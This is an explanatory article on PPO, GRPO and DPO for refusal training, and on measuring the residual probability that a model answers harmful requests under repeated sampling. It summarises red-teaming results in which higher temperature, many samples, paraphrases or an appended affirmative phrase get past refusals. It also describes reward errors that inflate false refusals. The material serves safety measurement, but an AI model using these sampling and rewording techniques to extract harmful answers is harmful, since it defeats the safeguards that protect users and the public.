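# On-policy reinforcement learning versus offline preference optimization for refusals that hold under repeated sampling

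## Refusal training and the two ways of using preference data

In refusal training, developers teach a language model to decline requests for harmful help, such as instructions for building a weapon or a script for a fraud. Much of this training relies on preference data, which records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or another model judged better. Developers use this data in two main ways. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training, a scoring system grades them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In offline preference optimization, the model trains on pairs of responses collected beforehand and writes no new ones during training. The best-known offline method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

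Either approach can produce a model that refuses nearly every harmful request. But a model's responses vary between samples, so a request that fails on the first attempt may succeed on the fiftieth. A user who wants the harmful answer needs only one success and can ask as often as the service allows.

### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one of them. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of these steps:

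π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) · …

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy, π, is its probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The distribution puts some probability on refusals and some, perhaps very little, on harmful answers.

Two decoding settings change those shares without touching the model. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formulas for both. Temperature acts on the raw scores, or logits, from which the model computes its probabilities. If token i has logit uᵢ and the temperature is T, then

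p(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

At T = 1 the probabilities are the model's own. Lower temperatures favor the tokens that were already likely, and as T approaches zero the top token always wins, which practitioners call greedy decoding. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, cuts off the tail instead. It keeps the smallest set V of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the rest, and rescales what remains:

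p′(i) = p(i) / (total probability of V) if i is in V, and 0 otherwise

Holtzman and colleagues proposed it because tens of thousands of individually unlikely tokens together hold enough probability to derail a text.

Temperature and top-p can greatly change how often a model refuses. Suppose that a response can open with only two tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer, and that the refusal token's logit is higher by 5. The harmful opening then appears about once in 150 samples at temperature 1, once in 22,000 at temperature 0.5, and once in 29 at temperature 1.5. With temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 it never appears, because the refusal token's probability alone exceeds the top-p threshold. The model is the same in all four cases, so a refusal rate describes a model together with its decoding settings, and a test at strict settings can miss a harmful answer that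 the model could still give at looser ones. Training and testing often use different settings. For example, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, drew their training samples at temperature 1.0 and top-p 1.0 but tested at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9.

### From demonstrations to a penalized reward

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its InstructGPT models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to demonstrate good responses, then trained GPT-3 to raise the probability of those responses token by token. The dataset for this stage had about 13,000 prompts. In refusal training, the demonstration for a harmful request is a refusal. These demonstrations show the model what to write but not what to avoid.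 The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference policy, π_ref, and later training should keep the model close to it.

Preference data includes bad examples as well as good ones. Each preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Whether such pairs teach refusal depends on the labelers' criteria. OpenAI's labelers put helpfulness first in the training data, even where a request might be harmful, and put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a different rule for its safety pairs, preferring the more helpful response if both are safe and the safer one otherwise. Training with the same algorithm on the two datasets would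 produce quite different behavior.

To turn pairs into a training signal, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and the chance that a labeler prefers y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. A reward model is a network that estimates r. Developers typically copy the fine-tuned model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimize −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the pairs. The trained model is fallible. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data was not used in training with 69.6% accuracy.

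The reward model then defines a goal for the policy, the KL-penalized objective:

maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y sampled from π

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over responses that π writes. A response that the new policy writes ten times as often as the reference policy receives a penalty of about 2.3β. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so evaluating them requires fresh samples from the model in training, as *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out for the KL term.

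### PPO and GRPO: scoring the model's own samples

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games, alternates between sampling and updating. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the reward model scores each one, less the KL penalty. A further network, the value function, estimates the score to expect at each point in the response. The gap between the actual result and this estimate is the advantage, A. A policy-gradient update then moves the log-probability of each sampled token up or down in proportion to A, so a harmful response that scores worse than expected loses probability. PPO takes several update steps on each batch, which saves on sampling but lets the policy drift away from the version that wrote the batch. To contain the drift, PPO tracks the ratio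 q of a token's new probability to its old one and maximizes

min( q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip holds q inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. For a token with negative advantage, the incentive to push further disappears once its probability has fallen to 80% of the old value. The limit matters a good deal in practice. On seven robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

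*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which removes the value function. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in that paper, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO keeps the clipping and moves the KL penalty from the reward into the loss. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO saves memory because developers no longer need to hold a value network alongside the policy and the reference policy. Suppose a grader gives 1 to a refusal and 0 to a harmful answer. If 63 responses are refusals and one is harmful, the harmful response receives an advantage of about −7.9 and each refusal about +0.13, so the update pushes strongly against the harmful response. If all 64 are refusals,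 every advantage is zero, and the prompt contributes only the KL term to the update.

### DPO: training on the pair itself

Rafailov and colleagues removed both the separate reward model and the sampling. They started from the fact that the KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, which lets one read a reward off any policy: apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, r(x, y) equals β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). In the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only differences, the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy alone, averaged over the fixed pairs:

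L = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

The gradient of this loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected response, with equal weight. That weight is larger when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the ranking improves. At the start of training, when π equals π_ref, it is one half for every pair. With β at 0.1, it has dropped to 0.12 by the time training has multiplied the odds of y⁺ over y⁻ by e²⁰. That factor is nearly half a billion, but spread over a response of 200 tokens it is a modest shift in each. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weighting.

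For a refusal pair, DPO makes the written refusal more likely relative to the written harmful answer. The loss includes no other responses to the prompt. The gradient pushes the refusal's probability up and the harmful answer's down, but both probabilities depend on the same weights, so this does not guarantee that either one moves in the intended direction.

### Three choices behind "online versus offline"

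Researchers commonly call PPO an online method and DPO an offline one. These labels combine three choices that a developer can make independently: where the training responses come from, whether anything can score new responses during training, and what kind of loss produces the update.

Preference data can be on-policy to different degrees. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) distinguish two gaps between the training responses and the policy's own. One exists from the start if a different model generated the dataset. The other develops gradually, even if the reference policy generated every pair, because the policy changes as it learns. Lanchantin and colleagues varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. Refreshing after every update is fully online, never refreshing is offline, and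 they also tried intervals of 5, 10 and 100 updates. The refresh interval affects coverage, meaning how well the training responses represent those that the trained model may produce.

These methods need a way to grade new responses. The grader may be a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a fixed rule such as a check on a mathematical answer, and it need not add any new human judgment. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, stress that PPO's fresh samples are usually scored by a reward model trained on the same offline pairs. A reward model may still help even without fresh samples. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, fitted an explicit preference model to the offline data and then used its probabilities as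 soft labels in offline training. They report that this performed about as well as DPO with repeated resampling and took about 42% less training time. The result suggests that some of the benefit attributed to fresh samples comes from the grader, but the benchmarks test general chat quality and other tasks, so it doesn't show that the same holds for refusals.

A policy-gradient loss uses a graded score for each response, while the DPO loss uses the contrast between two responses. The losses are more similar than this suggests. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradients of supervised fine-tuning, DPO, PPO and GRPO as the gradient of a token's log-probability times a coefficient, which each method sets differently. The coefficient is always 1 in supervised fine-tuning but can be negative in PPO, GRPO and DPO. Tajwar and colleagues accordingly class both PPO and DPO as methods that actively lower the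 probability of bad responses.

Two variants of DPO mix these choices. Iterative DPO works in rounds. Xiong, Dong and colleagues gave an early version in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In the form that Zhang and colleagues describe, developers fit a preference model to the offline pairs, have the latest policy write several responses to each prompt, use the preference model to pick the best and the worst, and run ordinary DPO on the new pairs, then repeat the process. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a practical guide to such pipelines, credits the Claude and Llama 2 projects with showing that repeated collection can improve a model significantly. Online DPO shortens each round to a single step. In the version by Guo and colleagues, the current policy writes two responses, a language model chooses between them, and the DPO loss updates the policy immediately.

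| Method | Who writes the training responses | Scoring of new responses during training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The current policy, with several updates per batch | Yes, usually by a reward model | Policy gradient, with a value function |
| GRPO | The current policy, in groups per prompt | Yes, by a reward model or a rule | Policy gradient, with the group's mean as baseline |
| DPO | The reference policy or other models, before training | No | Contrast within a pair |
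| Iterative DPO | The latest policy, at the start of each round | Yes, between rounds, usually by a reward model | Contrast within a pair |
| Online DPO | The current policy, at every step | Yes, by a language model or a reward model | Contrast within a pair |

PPO and DPO differ in every column, so if one beats the other, we can't tell which difference was responsible. Iterative and online DPO are useful because they keep the contrastive loss and change the rest. Lanchantin and colleagues made such a comparison on mathematics and instruction following, and found that online DPO and GRPO performed similarly and both did much better than offline DPO. At least on those tasks, the loss seems to have mattered less than how fresh the responses were and how they were scored.

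Average accuracy on mathematics is a poor guide to rare failures of refusal, however. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, sampling each request 20 times across four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests drew a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full compliance. In one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than any other category. Some of the variation between samples is grading noise, and some comes from models alternating between a refusal and a hedged partial answer. On the other hand, 20 samples will nearly always miss a harmful answer that occurs once in a thousand.

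Larsen did not compare training methods, and the mechanics above do not show which should leave less probability on rare harmful completions. PPO and GRPO can penalize a harmful response only if the policy generates it during training. DPO can penalize one that the policy would generate once in a million attempts, but only if it is in the dataset.

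## The unsafe probability left on a prompt, and how it is measured

One number per prompt describes how much harm refusal training has left behind. The unsafe probability of a prompt x is the total probability that the trained policy places on harmful responses:

ρ(x) = Σ π(y|x), summed over all harmful responses y

Here π is the distribution after temperature and top-p are applied, so ρ(x) is defined only for stated decoding settings. ρ(x) also depends on what counts as harmful. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge, which flags borderline answers, produces a higher rate for the same model.

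### From one sample to many

A single sample is safe with probability 1 − ρ. If samples are independent, N of them are all safe with probability (1 − ρ)^N, and so

P(at least one harmful response in N samples) = 1 − (1 − ρ)^N

For small ρ, the chance of at least one harmful response in N samples depends almost entirely on the product Nρ. It is just under 10% when Nρ is 0.1, about 63% when it is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. If ρ is 0.001, 100 samples will probably all be safe, but 1,000 will probably include a harmful one.

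For independent samples from an unchanged prompt, the average wait for the first harmful response is exactly 1/ρ samples. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) studies this waiting time directly, partly because samples are not always independent. A chat service that regenerates an answer may take the earlier answers into account, and an attacker often rewords the request after a refusal. The waiting time is still defined in those cases, but no single ρ describes them.

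The formula can also be used to define tail-robust refusal numerically. If a developer will accept a 1% chance that 10,000 samples of a prompt include a harmful one, ρ can be at most about one in a million at every temperature and top-p value that users ordinarily choose. Even that rate may be too high for a popular service. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a service answering a million queries a day at that rate would still produce one harmful output a day on average.

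### Why the average unsafe rate is not enough

Most safety tests draw one response per prompt and report the share of responses that are harmful, which estimates the average of ρ(x) over the prompts. The success rate at N is the share of harmful prompts for which at least one of N responses is harmful. Its expected value is the average of 1 − (1 − ρ(x))^N.

Suppose models A and B both have an average unsafe rate of 1%. In model A, every prompt has a ρ of 1%, while in model B, 1% of prompts always draw a harmful answer and the rest never do. A test with one response per prompt has the same expected result for both models. With 100 samples per prompt, about 63% of prompts draw at least one harmful answer from model A, compared with 1% from model B. For any given average, the success rate at N is highest when every prompt has the same ρ.

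The difference matters only when someone repeats the same query. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) distinguishes repeated attempts on one harmful query from attempts that each use a new, randomly chosen query. With new queries, only the average unsafe probability across queries matters, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed against either model about 63% of the time.

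A training method can therefore lower the average unsafe rate while barely changing the success rate under repeated sampling. Suppose that 0.5% of prompts always fail and the rest have a ρ of 0.5%. If further training lowers ρ to 0.5% on the worst prompts too, the average unsafe rate halves from 1% to 0.5%, but the success rate at 100 falls only from 39.7% to 39.4%.

Released models show similar reversals. Angell and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, with no jailbreak added, and sampled 10,000 responses to each at temperature 1. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%. Llama looked safer than Qwen at small sample sizes, but less safe after about 1,000 samples. Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant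 of the five models, rose from 0.3% to 18%.

### How decoding changes the unsafe probability

Sampling at temperature T changes the odds between any two tokens by raising them to the power 1/T. Suppose that at temperature 1 a harmful opening has probability 1% and a refusal has 99%, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favor of refusal. At temperature 2 the odds fall to the square root of that, about 10 to 1, and the harmful opening's probability rises to about 9%. If every harmful opening led to a harmful answer, the chance of seeing at least one in 64 samples would rise from 47% to 99.8%. With a real vocabulary, a higher temperature also raises the probability of thousands of irrelevant tokens, so some of the probability that refusals lose goes to nonsense.

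*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) credits *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) with showing that changing the decoding settings alone could substantially raise the rate of harmful completions in aligned open models. Howard, Su and colleagues ran seven newer models on 2,650 prompts, identified the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, and sampled ten responses to each. At temperature 2, an average of 91.9% of the sampled responses were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, between 14.5% and 38% of the refused prompts drew at least one coherent answer that was not a refusal. Not all of those answers were harmful, since the prompts included harmless ones that a model might refuse by mistake.

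Other measurements seem to conflict. Larsen found that refusal decisions became less stable as temperature rose. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of prompts whose label changed between random seeds increased from 5% at temperature 0 to 24% at temperature 1. Yet full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that some high-temperature responses were too incoherent to count as compliance.

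Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a better way to reconcile the findings. They estimated a success probability for each of 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the distribution across prompts changed a lot. Near temperature 0, a model behaves like model B above, because each prompt succeeds either almost always or almost never. As temperature rises, more prompts succeed some of the time, which is closer to model A. The success rate at N can therefore climb while the average stays the same, so safety tests that report only the average at several temperatures may miss the main effect.

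Developers can change decoding as well as training. Howard and colleagues' method checks whether the greedy response begins as a refusal and, if so, returns that refusal instead of a sample. It raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The check lowers ρ for users of a hosted service, but it does not change the policy, and anyone who runs the weights on their own machine can omit it.

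### What repeated sampling has found

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, measured success rates at three sample sizes. They took 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks of harmful requests and drew independent samples at temperature 1 and top-p 1, with no limit on the vocabulary. A safety classifier built on Mistral 7B decided whether each response was harmful. These are their results on the AdvBench benchmark:

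| Model | 16 samples | 64 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29% | 67% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49% | 75% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26% | 60% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | not reported | 15% | 56% |

AdvBench was the hardest of the four benchmarks to break at 16 samples. Averaged over all four benchmarks and the four smaller models, the success rate was 45% at 16 samples, 70% at 64 and about 97% at 1,024.

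The growth with N also shows that ρ differs widely between prompts. If every AdvBench prompt had the same ρ for Llama-2-7B-chat, a success rate of 9% at 16 samples would imply 31% at 64 and nearly 100% at 1,024, but the measured rates are 18% and 73%. A few prompts fail often, while more than half failed for the first time between the 65th and the 1,024th sample, which suggests that many have a ρ between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. A test with one response per prompt would rarely catch these.

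The pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Hajra and colleagues added a fixed random suffix to every prompt to make the responses more varied, so they did not measure ρ for the plain requests. Angell and colleagues used different prompts and a different judge, and found harmful answers from Qwen2.5 7B on only 64% of requests after 10,000 samples. Hajra and colleagues found them on at least 98% of requests in every benchmark after 1,024 samples.

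Small changes to a prompt can greatly increase the probability of an unsafe response. When Hajra and colleagues appended a short affirmative phrase to the AdvBench requests, the attack success rate against Qwen3-32B at 64 samples rose from 15% to 99%. Even ordinary rewording can have a large effect. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more persuasive. For one question about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Phi-4's unsafe probability was about one in a million for the original wording and 19% for the worst paraphrase. A low ρ(x) on a benchmark prompt is therefore weak evidence that ρ is low when the same request is worded differently.

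These figures don't show whether on-policy or offline training works better, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data, refusal examples and the sequence of training stages, any of which could account for the gaps. The two Llama 2 models had success rates of 18% and 67% at 64 samples on AdvBench, with the larger model doing worse. In the Qwen3 family, the larger model did better. A fair comparison would start from one model and one set of prompts, change only the training method, and then sample each resulting model many times. Hajra and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on different sets of harmful responses, but they used GRPO for all of them. Researchers who have trained PPO and DPO models side by side have mostly measured the average unsafe rate.

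### What a clean run of samples proves

Suppose that n samples of a prompt contain no harmful response. This does not mean that ρ is zero. The usual 95% upper bound is the largest ρ that would still give such a clean run 5% of the time:

(1 − ρ)^n = 0.05, so ρ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

300 clean samples of a prompt show only that ρ is below about 1%. With 3,000 the bound is 0.1%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million. The samples must all come from the same prompt. One clean response to each of 300 different prompts bounds the average ρ at about 1%, which is compatible with a few prompts that always fail.

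When some harmful responses appear, the Clopper-Pearson interval gives exact lower and upper limits on ρ. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 samples put ρ between about 0.05% and 0.18%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when none appear, the lower limit is zero, and the samples are not enough to tell whether a failure is rare or impossible.

Comparing two training methods is harder still. Kaur calculates how much a clean result, meaning no harmful responses, should shift belief between two possible failure rates. With 520 trials, the size of AdvBench, a clean result is 77% as likely at a rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps to tell them apart. Exactly one harmful response would be somewhat stronger evidence, since it is about 1.5 times as likely at the higher rate. By Kaur's formula, it would take about 46,000 clean trials to favor a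 rate of 0.005% over 0.01% by ten to one.

To make better use of a limited sampling budget, Davidov and colleagues decide in advance how many samples to draw for each prompt. They treat a prompt that has not yet produced an unsafe response much as a medical statistician treats a patient who is still alive when a trial ends. For a new prompt, their method predicts a number of samples that should all be safe, with a reliability such as 90%. This guarantee holds on average over prompts, so it does not bound ρ for any particular prompt, but it can help a service set usage limits.

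### Judge errors

A study with thousands of responses per prompt needs an automatic judge, and the judge's mistakes can outnumber the harmful responses. If the judge catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones, then

flagged rate = s · ρ + f · (1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.01% and a judge catches 90% of harmful responses with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the judge flags 0.51% of responses, and about 98% of those flags are wrong. False alarms especially affect success rates at large N. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would by itself make 64% of perfectly safe prompts look like failures at 1,024 samples per prompt. This is a reason for caution about the right-hand column of Hajra and colleagues' results.

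Judges in current use may well err at such rates. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels on responses to adversarial attacks. The judges significantly overestimated the attacks' success and on average did only slightly better than chance. Larsen's two judges, both large language models, agreed on 89% of the responses that both had labelled as refusal, partial answer or compliance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model gave 100 answers to each of 50 plain requests at temperature 0.8. Different evaluation procedures gave very different success rates for the same answers, and manual inspection found at least one success for about 42% of the requests. Repeated sampling therefore uncovers real failures, but the number a study reports can depend largely on its judge.

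When few responses are flagged, people can reread them and discard the false alarms, but finding missed harm would mean reading a great many apparent refusals. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) develops statistical tests of whether a model's unsafe rate exceeds a threshold when the judge is imperfect, but its experiments use thresholds of 1% and above. Judge errors are most troublesome for a comparison of training methods if they differ between the models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* warns that a model's response style can cause the judge to miss harm and make the model look robust. If PPO and DPO produce refusals in different styles, part of the measured gap between them could come from the judge.

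### Estimating events too rare to sample

Importance sampling offers a way around the sample sizes above. Instead of sampling from the policy π, one samples from a less safe distribution q and reweights the results:

ρ(x) = E[ h(y) · π(y|x) / q(y|x) ], with y sampled from q

where h(y) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If q writes a particular harmful response a thousand times as often as π does, each occurrence counts for one thousandth. The estimate is correct on average provided that q can write everything harmful that π can. In practice, if q seldom writes some kind of harm that π does produce, most runs will miss it and come out too low.

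Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested the idea in a simplified setting. They drew random inputs for transformers with one, two or four layers and estimated how often the model's top choice would be a given token. They used about four billion samples to establish the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. With about 65,000 model calls, importance sampling did better than extrapolating from the model's internal activations, and both did better than plain sampling. These probabilities differ from ρ(x) because the randomness is in the inputs and decoding is greedy. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with adaptive sampling in activation space.

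In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the unsafe probability of each query to predict the highest probability among many more queries than a developer can test. They transform each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory suggests that the highest scores should grow linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In tests on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecast of the worst query's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

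Most of these experiments used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a model can compute that in a single pass. This probability is only a lower bound on ρ, since the same information can be worded in many other ways. The method also assumes future queries resemble the tested ones. It extrapolates across prompts, so it still needs a good estimate of ρ for each prompt in the test set.

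Angell and colleagues supply such an estimate. They build q from the model under test by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes compliance more likely. To keep q close to the original, they can blend the two models' probabilities or return to the original model after the opening tokens. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, using 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling needs. They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per prompt, which is too few to confirm much smaller probabilities. Some of their estimates are far smaller, including one of about five in a trillion for Phi-4, and these depend on q covering every way the model might fail. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

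Several groups extended this work in 2026. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe the field as "still in its infancy". *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares another estimator with Angell and colleagues' on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It uses 1,024 samples for each method and 10,000 direct samples as the reference. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses how to guide the search. A model that could detect when a response was becoming harmful would help, but training one requires examples, and ordinary sampling yields only one per 1/ρ attempts. The paper therefore separates the signal that guides the search from the definition of the harmful event.

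*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) comes closest to comparing training methods. It tests whether fine-tuning made a rare failure rarer. Two thousand samples from each model typically contained no failures, which gave only an upper limit on each rate. A much larger run showed that the fine-tuned model failed less often, with 95% intervals that did not overlap. The proposed shortcut reverses the change fine-tuning made to the logits until failures are common enough to count, then estimates the original rate from those counts. The same design could compare PPO-trained and DPO-trained copies of one reference policy, though the extrapolation would need a check by direct sampling for each method.

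## The optimum both methods aim at, and the harm it leaves possible

PPO and DPO both start from the KL-penalized objective, which has an exact solution. The solution gives how likely a harmful response to each prompt would still be after perfect training. That probability is zero only if the reference policy could never write a harmful response to the prompt.

### The exact solution

For one prompt x, let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses y, and define a new policy:

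π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

This policy multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Substituting this for the reward turns the KL-penalized objective into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

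The first term is the same for every policy π. The KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the single best policy.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) derives the DPO loss step by step from the same reward formula by substituting the policy in training for the unknown π*. PPO and DPO are therefore two ways of approaching the same optimum.

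The formula also shows what happens to harmful responses. Suppose that a prompt draws only refusals and harmful answers, and that every refusal scores higher than every harmful answer by the same amount Δ. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z(x), and the odds of harm under the optimum are

ρ* / (1 − ρ*) = ρ_ref / (1 − ρ_ref) · exp(−Δ / β)

Suppose a reference policy has a ρ of 10% and Δ is 2, which means labelers prefer the refusal 88% of the time. With β at 0.5, the odds of a harmful response shrink by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, and ρ falls to about 0.2%. A set of 1,000 samples would still have about an 87% chance of including a harmful response. With β at 0.1, ρ falls to about 2 in ten billion, and even a million samples would almost certainly include none.

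The optimum makes harm rarer but never impossible. This fits the suggestion in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that conventional alignment may provide "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion". The optimal policy may still comply more often than it refuses. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the odds formula in logarithms, where training adds Δ/β to the reference policy's log-odds of refusing. If the reference policy complies 99% of the time, Δ is 2 and β is 0.5, the optimal policy still complies about 64% of the time.

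### What a smaller β costs

Making β very small magnifies the reward model's mistakes along with its correct judgments. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show that the true reward lost by optimizing an imperfect reward model depends on the exponential of the error divided by β. Overrating a response by 1 multiplies its odds by about 7 when β is 0.5 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

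Such errors can set a lower limit on ρ. Suppose that, in the example above, the reward model misses one in a thousand of the reference policy's harmful answers and scores them as highly as refusals. With β at 0.1, the optimum then has a ρ of about 1 in 9,000 instead of 2 in ten billion. Lowering β further would not help, because nearly all the remaining harm would come from answers that the reward model scores as highly as refusals.

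False refusals grow in the same way. If the reference policy refuses a harmless question 5% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores refusing 0.5 higher than helping, the optimum refuses about 13% of the time when β is 0.5 and about 89% when β is 0.1. A developer can't easily avoid this by choosing β for each prompt, since standard training uses one value for all of them. Hu and colleagues prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that DPO and a broad family of similar losses cannot improve a policy where the reference is poor without making it worse where the reference is already ideal.

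Better reward models address the problem more directly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that averaging several of them removes independent errors but not the errors they all share. Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may well make the same errors about what counts as harmful.

### When PPO and DPO would leave the same tail

If both methods reached π* for the same reward, reference policy and β, they would leave the same ρ on every prompt. So if their tails differ, at least one of the assumptions behind that result must have failed. Those assumptions are that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the data are unlimited and cover every response the reference policy can produce, that the models can represent the right reward and policy, and that optimization is exact.

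The Bradley-Terry premise is doubtful for safety data. A Δ of 2 implies that about 12% of labels favor the harmful answer. When labelers follow a rule such as "always prefer the safer response", nearly all labels favor the safer answer and no finite Δ fits them. The gap that training produces then depends on when training stops and what else limits the gap, and these may differ between a reward model and DPO.

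Yang and colleagues go further and argue that the equivalence fails whenever π* still favors the response that people reject. The derivation above does not require π* to favor the response people prefer. With unlimited labels in Bradley-Terry proportions, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's odds between the two responses equal those of π*, whichever response π* makes more likely. Their warning is stronger when every label marks the same response as preferred, because DPO can then reach solutions far from π*.

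*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO with two-stage training, in which developers fit a reward model and then optimize the policy against it. Both methods reach π* if the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy can represent π*. If only the policy is too limited, two-stage training does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better, and sampling fresh pairs for online DPO does not always close the gap. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as two-stage training, because it does not use one. If both are too limited, either method may do better.

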